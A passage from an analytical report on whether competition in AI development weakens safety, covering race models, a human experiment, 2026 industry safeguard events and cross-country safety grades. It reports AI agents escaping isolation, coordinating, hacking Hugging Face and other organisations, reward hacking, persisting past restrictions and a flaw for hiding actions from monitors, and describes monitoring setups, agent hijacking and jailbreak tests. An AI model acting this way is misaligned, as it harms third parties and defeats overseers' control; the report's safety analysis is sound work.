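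In this model, faster progress therefore makes unsafe development more attractive if it brings a decisive prize closer, even when rivals are no more hostile than before. A widespread belief that the prize is close could have the same effect, even if it is wrong.

### More competitors

The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. In the model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide their resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the chance of a disaster rises.

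Restricting resources such as computing power doesn't always make this race safer. When only a few firms compete, extra resources can let them put more into both safety and speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A publicly funded project that put safety first could also lead private firms to be more careful.

Gan similarly finds that catastrophe becomes more likely as the number of companies grows, but he uses a different model, in which each company keeps its own computing power when another enters. With two companies, each puts 11% of its computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, each puts in 50%, and the chance is 75%. With four, the figures are 95% and 81%.

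An exception in the basic model is that more teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. With µ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

Gul sees China's dozens of capable developers as a strength. If Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are right, having so many could also make those developers less careful. But their result applies to firms that believe they could be first to build artificial general intelligence, and many Chinese companies may just be trying to sell a cheap, useful model.

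The models also differ on how much one company can achieve by holding back. In the Chicago model, a company that convincingly commits to safety leads its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's main scenario, when one of three companies almost stops capability research, the other two reduce the share of computing power they devote to it only from 50% to 35%. The resulting reduction in risk is 27% of what the same limit on all three companies would achieve.

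### Does fear of a shared disaster stop a race?

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that firms may keep racing even when a disaster would hurt all of them and they expect the technology to do more harm than good. Suppose each firm would lose 100 in a disaster and gain 20 by winning, and two rivals that are already racing create a 30% chance of disaster. A third firm that stays out expects to lose 30. If it joins, the chance of disaster rises to 32%, but the firm gets a one-in-three chance of winning if no disaster happens. Its expected loss falls to about 27.5, so it joins, although all three would be better off if nobody raced.

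*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this reasoning with a model in which players compete for a winner-take-all prize. A disaster would hurt each player just as much if a rival caused it, so letting the rival go first offers no protection. The harm from a disaster therefore cancels out of each player's decision, and they race however large that harm would be.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion. In their model, according to Gan, racing can continue forever when the shared danger is low, but not when it is high. The conclusions probably differ because of what a player gains by slowing down. A player whose own speed adds to the danger becomes safer by slowing down, whatever its rival does, but if the rival will take the same gamble anyway, slowing down only gives up the prize. A government's view of how much danger its own companies add could therefore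 matter as much as its view of how dangerous AI is.

### How much risk racing might add

Gan's model also estimates how much racing raises the risk of catastrophe. Three equal companies decide how much of their computing power to devote to capability research as they develop AI that surpasses human scientists. In the main scenario they devote half, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%, so racing adds 69 percentage points. In a milder scenario the chance is 25% with racing and 3.8% with the rule, a difference of 21 points.

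Companies in this model race partly because each ignores the two thirds of the danger it creates that falls on its two rivals, and partly because each hopes to take the commercial prize from the others. These causes reinforce each other, so the share of the gap attributed to the prize depends on which cause is removed first. In the main scenario, removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap if companies still ignore the danger to their rivals, but only 39% if they already take it into account. The average of these two figures is 65%, and the equivalent average in the milder scenario is 44%.

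These figures are also hypothetical. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. The model is therefore not evidence that real competition is that strong. He reports that the companies would not choose this, however strong the contest, if the risk at full speed were below about 12%. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, though the questions weren't specifically about development at full speed.

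The common rule also nearly halts capability research, cutting it to 0.06% of computing power. The companies still finish because their computing power keeps growing. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best common rule leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, so it removes only 28 of the 69 points. The benefit depends entirely on safety research making progress in the meantime. Without that progress, neither the companies nor the common rule would slow development in the model.

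While the race continues, requiring more safety work reduces risk by less than it otherwise would, because developers respond to greater safety by moving faster, as in Stafford and colleagues' model. If every company had to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the companies would raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, using computing power that had served customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%.

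Gan finds that complete openness would end the race. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. He leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the findings.

### Which results depend on the model

| Claim | Where it holds | Where it fails or reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Greater enmity, or a bigger reward for coming first, raises risk | Armstrong and colleagues, Emery and colleagues, Stafford and colleagues, Gan | None of these models |
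| More competitors raise risk | University of Chicago, Gan, most cases in Armstrong and colleagues | Armstrong and colleagues, if teams know only their own capability and it matters a lot |
| A close race is more dangerous | Armstrong and colleagues, with public information | Stafford and colleagues, if the states are hostile and the follower is capable |
| Knowing rivals' capabilities raises risk | Most cases in Armstrong and colleagues | Emery and colleagues, if luck matters enough |
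| A large shared danger stops the race | Fudenberg and Koh | *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* |

The most reliable result is that risk rises with the advantage of arriving first. This suggests that governments could make AI safer by reducing how much worse off the loser would be, even if they couldn't change how fast anyone developed AI. The effects of a closer race or of better information about rivals are much less certain, so the models give no general reason to prefer a wide or narrow gap between the United States and China.

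The models share the assumption that safety work slows development, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models governments choosing between racing and a moratorium, makes the same assumption. It is plausible for long tests before release and for work on dangers that customers never see, but less so for work that makes an AI model follow instructions reliably, which can make it both safer and more useful. Competition might encourage such work while discouraging precautions that benefit only outsiders.

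### An experiment with pairs of people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a game much like the repeated race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies, and analysed the choices of 338. The participants, who were not a student sample, were 28 or 29 years old on average, and 44% were South African.

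Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other person. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game, so the average length was nine rounds. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

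Only players who won or tied could lose everything they had earned in the race. Their risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The table shows what a player could expect from always making the same choice.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | You Unsafe, rival Safe | You Safe, rival Unsafe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
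| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At the two higher levels of risk, a pair did far better if both players stayed safe than if both stayed unsafe. But against a rival who always chose Safe, a player could win by half a step by choosing Unsafe just once. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, this carried a 10% risk and had an expected payoff of 99, compared with 59 for a tie. The game was therefore very decisive in Emery and colleagues' sense, and a player who fell even slightly behind stood to lose the whole prize.

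Participants chose Unsafe in 58% of rounds, excluding the first. The average was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. (A figure caption in the paper reverses this difference, but the paper's table of averages is clear.) The data did not support either of the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had made in advance: that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would affect how often they chose it.

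Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. In their main analysis, the best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe as if the rival had just chosen Safe. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a safe move would have about a 65% to 70% chance after an unsafe one. In a separate analysis that allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

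The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have about a 54% chance when half a step behind. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis ignored players' first moves. The estimate changed direction among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, with those ahead more likely to choose it again. When players were not separated by their last moves, those behind showed no clear tendency to take more risks.

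The experiment also has no group playing without a rival, so it can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices. Unsafe development paid more in every round, and some people might have chosen it just as often alone. Results for different levels of risk are harder to compare because the researchers ran the three versions at different times and added the 10% version after seeing how people behaved in the others. The players differed too, with South Africans making up 69% of them in the 10% version but only 23% in the 60% version.

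### From players to governments

The experiment provides little direct evidence about governments. Participants could earn a bonus of a few pounds, could not talk to the other player or make an agreement, and put nobody else in danger. A government facing a possible AI disaster has much more to lose, but some of the harm would fall on other countries. Participants also saw every choice their rival made, while governments often have to guess how careful a rival is being.

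The tendency to match a rival's behavior is more likely to carry over to governments, because people do the same in many other repeated games. If it does, open corner-cutting by one country could spread to others, and so could visible caution. The experiment gives less reason to think that the country in second place will be more reckless.

The race for the atomic bomb is a closer parallel. Emery and colleagues write that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Further calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but some of the scientists remained worried until the first test in 1945. The American government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got, which is the kind of uncertainty these models describe. But they also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear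 that Germany would lose the war.

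## What happened to safeguards as development sped up in 2025 and 2026

If competition and speed erode safety, we would expect to see shorter tests, weaker promises and more serious failures in 2025 and 2026. There were some of each, but there were also several pauses, which we would not expect in a simple race. Most of the evidence comes from American companies because they have disclosed the most.

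### Testing before release

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to check new models for danger. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its checks quicker and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. METR published its results on OpenAI's o3 model that month and cautioned that it had tested the model in a relatively short time.

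Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety report on the model. It told TechCrunch that it had tested the model before release and had held back the report because the release was experimental. During those weeks, people were using the model but outsiders couldn't check the testing, though the delay doesn't prove that the testing was short.

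OpenAI's answer could be right, since software can do in hours what once took people weeks. To check, researchers could run a long, human-led test on a model that had passed a short automated one. If the long test found serious faults that the short one had missed, the rush would have weakened the safety check. If it found nothing new, the short test was more efficient.

Some model releases were delayed much longer in 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Claude Mythos back from February until June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Some of that time may have gone to building protections against misuse rather than to testing. Still, testing time did not shrink uniformly across the industry. Companies seem to wait longer when a model worries them, which is reassuring only if their first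 tests are good enough to identify the models they should worry about.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, promised that the company would pause if its safeguards were inadequate for its next models. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that promise and relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

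This is the clearest match in the record for the claim that rivalry weakens safety commitments, because the new condition is about rivals. It resembles the leader's position in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a company can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

Competition may be only part of the reason Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The promise also depended on tests of whether safeguards are adequate, and Anthropic may have lost confidence in those tests. If rivals made the same promise, Anthropic restoring its own would mean that competition had been the obstacle, while still declining would mean that the problem was probably the promise itself.

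A company can also weaken a promise without weakening its safeguards. Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed training its next model so that it could improve security and alignment, even though, by Amodei's account, American companies were rarely more than a few months apart.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known failure is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August, OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR published its own, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

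OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must find and use a flaw in a given piece of software. It meant the agents to work in isolation from one another. According to METR, about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

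OpenAI treats the attack as a case of reward hacking, in which agents complete a task in an unintended way to get a higher score. METR thinks the agents' main aim was to understand the program that scored their work, rather than to steal answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had found the answers another way but expected the scorer to reject them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were found, so attacking another company did not raise the agents' scores.

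OpenAI missed several chances to prevent this. One of its teams saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Security staff opened an incident on 5 July and rebuilt the affected service, but the leaders in charge did not understand what the agents had been doing with it. By 8 July testing had resumed and agents were exchanging messages again. The intrusion into Hugging Face's servers began on 11 July. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

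METR's inquiry was independent but narrow. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Because there were so many long transcripts, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The inquiry did not cover how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings, so the only detailed account of those decisions is OpenAI's own.

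### What caused it

The best evidence concerns missing protections. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, covered much of its training but not these evaluations. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym. Running the same model with the software and instructions that ChatGPT's customers get could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Only these protections differed, so the test's setup clearly made a large difference.

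A hundredfold reduction in the share of agents that try to break out may still not be enough when agents work in large numbers. If 2% of 30,000 unprotected agents would try, that reduction would lower the number from 600 to six. Six could still be too many, because the main message board in July began with one agent, and others joined once they found it.

The agents' capability also mattered, because they combined several previously unknown software flaws, which a weaker system could not have done. OpenAI separately reports that a model built to keep working for long periods often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models stopped and returned to the user.

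Greater scale alone doesn't explain the attack, because the model behind most of it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which took the same tests and played a smaller part. Differences in their training may also have mattered. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. During the tests, agents had a reason to use what they had learned, because the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

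Researchers could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Running an older model in the July setup would show how much capability contributed. Training a copy of the newer model without the faulty rewards would show the effect of those rewards, and removing the impossible tasks from the benchmark would show the effect of those tasks.

The evidence for haste is weaker. OpenAI restarted testing within days of the July repair, before it understood what had gone wrong, which looks hasty. But more than six weeks passed between the first internal sighting and the break-in, and extra time would have helped only if somebody had used it to connect the warnings. METR did not examine whether the staff who let the tests continue faced a deadline, or how they handled similar alerts without one, and an investigator would need to know both.

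### Failures at other companies

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta also said that one or more of its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, Axios reports. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

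In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident, but it came after the company had spent weeks strengthening its security.

Misconfiguration was the immediate cause of the Anthropic and September cases, but capability may also have contributed. Suppose one test in 50 has a configuration error, and an old model has a 1% chance of exploiting it. One test in 5,000 then leads to a break-out. If a new model has a 50% chance, the figure rises to one in 100, even though the engineers make no more mistakes. To keep the old level of risk, they would have to cut their error rate fiftyfold.

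Speed adds to the danger if companies run more tests each month, or if hurried engineers make more errors. A company could check whether hurry causes errors by comparing error rates in tests prepared with and without a deadline. It could also run old and new models in the same faulty setup, with everything outside it simulated, to separate the effect of a model's capability from the effect of the configuration.

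METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. Investigators would ask what drove the behaviour and how training and working conditions produced it. Without these logs, outsiders mostly learn about incidents companies choose to describe, and can't tell whether they are typical.

### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI also paused training twice. The first pause followed the Hugging Face attack and lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The second pause followed the September incident and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.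 The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it ended on 1 October and that OpenAI announced this on 23 October.

| Company | Date in 2026 | What it held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and the possible hacking ability of its next model, Astra |
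| OpenAI | 11 days, ended 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model's use of a configuration error |
| OpenAI | Reported 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| Anthropic | November to at least January 2027 | The first stage of training for its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment |

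The row on GPT-6.1 Astra is based on a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Of the four, this case is closest to how safeguards are supposed to work, because a test found a fault in the model and the company dropped a planned release as a result. Greater capability may have made the fault more serious, but comparing the model with GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks would show whether the fault was new or the company had become stricter.

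The pauses are evidence against the strongest claim about competition, that no company can slow down unless its rivals do too. OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research", and neither company waited for its rivals to stop. But the pauses also support the worry that development can outpace safeguards, because OpenAI's models had become too capable for its existing protections and it needed time to build better ones.

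The pauses were short compared with the acceleration they were meant to offset. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, about 7% of a year, and some research continued throughout. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, as METR estimates, the company would still advance about 77% further in a year than before, even with six weeks of no progress.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model to make future models more capable. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and rivals. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later.

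Outsiders can verify little of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. It released new models in September and November. Its share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and Tech Trenches accepts that some part of the schedule probably did move, because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk.

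The cost to Anthropic is also hard to judge. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But a stock index was adding the company that same day, which forces some funds to buy its shares.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought companies still lacked serious preventative controls. A pause that follows a public scandal is weak evidence of what the company would do if nobody outside knew of the fault. A better test of competition's effect would compare how often companies delay a worrying model when a rival is about to release one with how often they do so when no rival is close.

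### Safety work done by AI

If AI speeds up safety work as much as it speeds up everything else, faster development does not have to leave safeguards behind. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. Before it restarted training in October, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents sometimes succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. One flaw was in a widely used data compression tool, so the exercise also helped people outside the company.

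AI systems now also do much of OpenAI's monitoring. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more advanced automated investigators. Staff who receive the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is harmless. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That test favours the monitors, because the company already knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

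The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. With a fixed number of chips, a company would have to cut that work by about 17% to run the monitoring. A company that skipped it could do about 20% more work with the same chips, which is the kind of temptation the race models describe.

It is too early to say whether AI is helping safeguards as much as it helps development. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI warns that it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. A useful measure would be the share of deliberately planted violations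 that monitors catch in each new generation of models. If that share fell while development accelerated, AI would be helping development more than safeguards.

### Why incident counts do not give a risk rate

Stanford HAI's AI Index counts 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. It is tempting to conclude that AI became 55% more dangerous. But the number of recorded incidents is roughly

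use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents that someone records,

and all three can change at once.

Dividing by use can reverse the trend. OpenAI reported about 300 million weekly ChatGPT users in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. McKinsey's surveys found that 78% of organisations used AI in 2024 and 88% in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 233 | 362 | Up 55% |
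| Incidents per 100 million weekly ChatGPT users | 78 | 45 | Down 42% |
| Incidents per percentage point of organisations using AI | 3.0 | 4.1 | Up 38% |

Neither measure of use is right for every incident. The number of ChatGPT users has little to do with self-driving car crashes, and the number of organisations using AI doesn't show how much they use it.

Changes in reporting matter just as much, and nobody knows what share of incidents is recorded. If people recorded 20% of incidents in 2024 and 30% in 2025, the true totals would be about 1,165 and 1,207, and almost all of the recorded rise would come from better reporting.

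Incident counts also give a fake video the same weight as an attack on critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face attack could count as one break-in, or as 700 if each agent counts separately, even though the agents were working together and their choices were far from independent. For failures like this one, the most useful measure would be the number of failures per hour of work by agents of similar capability under similar restrictions. Companies have figures for those hours but rarely publish them.

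Searching for incidents also increases the count. Since July, OpenAI has reviewed its models' past activity and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Without the review, some of those actions might never have been discovered. A country whose companies search their records and publish what they find can therefore look more dangerous than one whose companies do neither.

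## How safety practice compares across countries

If fast development makes AI less safe, countries that move quickly or are catching up should have weaker safeguards than others. Evaluators can check this by trying the same attacks on models from different countries and grading the developers on one scale, which is a better test than counting incidents.

Chinese models and companies do worse than the leading American ones on most of these measures. But the lowest grade went to a French company that is far behind both. The highest went to Anthropic, which was improving faster than any other developer, according to a July estimate by scaling01.

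### Attacks on DeepSeek's models

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises a September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Most of the 19 benchmarks measured capability, but CAISI also tested how easily an attacker could make each model do something harmful.

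In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website, hoping the agent will obey them instead of its user. CAISI found that in a simulated environment, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. The ratio doesn't give the actual hijacking rates. The American rate can't have been above about 8%, since 12 times that is nearly 100%, but it could have been far lower.

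CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model does not refuse it. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives slightly different figures, 95% to 100% and 5% to 12%, but they show the same contrast.

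According to TechRepublic, CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from their downloaded weights, so any filters on DeepSeek's own service did not affect the results. But open release alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because gpt-oss is also open-weight. If the 8% is a simple average of the four American models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything.

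### A Chinese model that resisted better

Ten months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported more mixed results for a more capable Chinese model. It rated GLM-5.2 as generally capable as GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. CAISI used the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks for each malicious task and each hiding place (emails, calendar entries and documents), and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system devised new attacks, the model resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

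GLM-5.2 refused dangerous requests less consistently. It turned down most of 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

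In these safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, including classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) where the developer uses them. It ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers, without any protections Z.ai might add to its online service. The comparison is realistic for someone who downloads the model, but less useful for judging whether Z.ai trained its model less carefully than OpenAI or Anthropic did.

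Another set of attacks produced a different ranking. In July 2026, F5, a company that sells security products, scored GLM-5.2 at 47 for resistance to manipulation, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B at 81, and Claude Sonnet 5 at 93, the highest score. The gap between the two Chinese models was nearly three times the gap between Qwen and Claude. F5's index reflects one vendor's choice of tests, but the result suggests that no single Chinese model should be treated as typical of the country.

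### Kimi K3 and hacking

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. With so few runs, K3's true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

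K3 was further behind on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. It was never able to run any code it chose on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so on 20 flaws on average.

None of these scores compares safeguards. To measure the American models' maximum capabilities, the evaluators switched off their system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. UK AISI and CAISI also report that K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

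A weaker model without effective safeguards can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that has them. Suppose an American model could complete an attack in 70% of attempts, but its safeguards block 95% of attempts. An attacker would succeed 3.5% of the time with that model, but 10% of the time with a weaker model that has no safeguards and can complete one attempt in ten.

### Grades for nine developers

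The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers both what developers do and how their models behave. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows each company's overall score, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, and three of its six grades. "Current harms" includes safety benchmarks, incidents and military use.

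| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States / Britain | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
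| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 if DeepMind counts as American, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic's and xAI's scores is almost twice the gap between those averages. Z.ai and Alibaba also score higher than both Meta and xAI on current harms, so the Chinese companies' low overall scores are due more to what they fail to test, plan or publish than to their performance on current harms.

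The scores don't consistently rise or fall with speed either. By scaling01's estimates, Z.ai was improving slightly faster than OpenAI and scored much lower, but Anthropic was the fastest and scored highest.

The reviewers relied mainly on public information, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. Answering the institute's survey counts towards the grade, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer. Mistral told AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral has a point, because one of the 37 indicators is whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by further training, which is very hard to do once the weights are public. But releasing weights doesn't explain why a company would publish no plan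 for severe risks.

The marks also exclude anything that happened after the June cut-off. OpenAI earned joint top marks for risk assessment about five weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Reviewers had already noted that OpenAI began broad internal use of its models before outside testing for that use had finished.

### Published risk frameworks

A risk framework sets out which dangers a company looks for, which results would concern it and how it would respond. The five American companies in the index have published one, but Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have not.

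The published frameworks have serious gaps. Few give numerical thresholds, so outsiders can't tell which test results would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI lets its leaders overrule its safety advisory group, and xAI names nobody with the authority to act on a breach. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause, as Anthropic did in February. Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do. These changes are the index's best evidence that competition erodes safety commitments, and they concern the leading companies rather than those catching up.

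China has AI safety frameworks written outside the companies. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published one for frontier models. It sets "red lines" that a model should never cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 signals that officials intend to write national standards for frontier risks. Neither document requires developers to test for these risks.

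The Future of Life Institute warns that the United States and China are hard to compare fairly. American companies often make voluntary promises, while Chinese companies tend to follow government rules, including drafts that aren't yet in force. The lack of a safety framework at a Chinese company is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than it would be at an American one. The reviewers still objected to leaving frontier risks entirely to the government, which they called "complete passivity".

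### Research on responsible AI

China does better in counts of research papers than in the company grades. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, a newsletter summary of Stanford's AI Index, gives the number of papers on responsible AI that selected conferences accepted. These papers cover topics such as bias and privacy as well as safety.

| Year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
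| 2024 | 788 | 322 |
| 2025 | 394 | 812 |

The American total fell by exactly half in one year while the Chinese total rose two and a half times. American researchers probably didn't lose interest that quickly, and a different selection of conferences or a new way of sorting papers could explain part of the change. The United States still has the larger total for 2019 to 2025.

China also publishes more AI research overall, with 17.8% of the world's AI papers in 2024 compared with 7.3% for the United States, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. Its lead in responsible AI papers in 2025 was smaller, at 2.1 to 1. Responsible AI may therefore make up a slightly larger share of American AI papers than of Chinese ones, though the two ratios come from different sets of papers and years.

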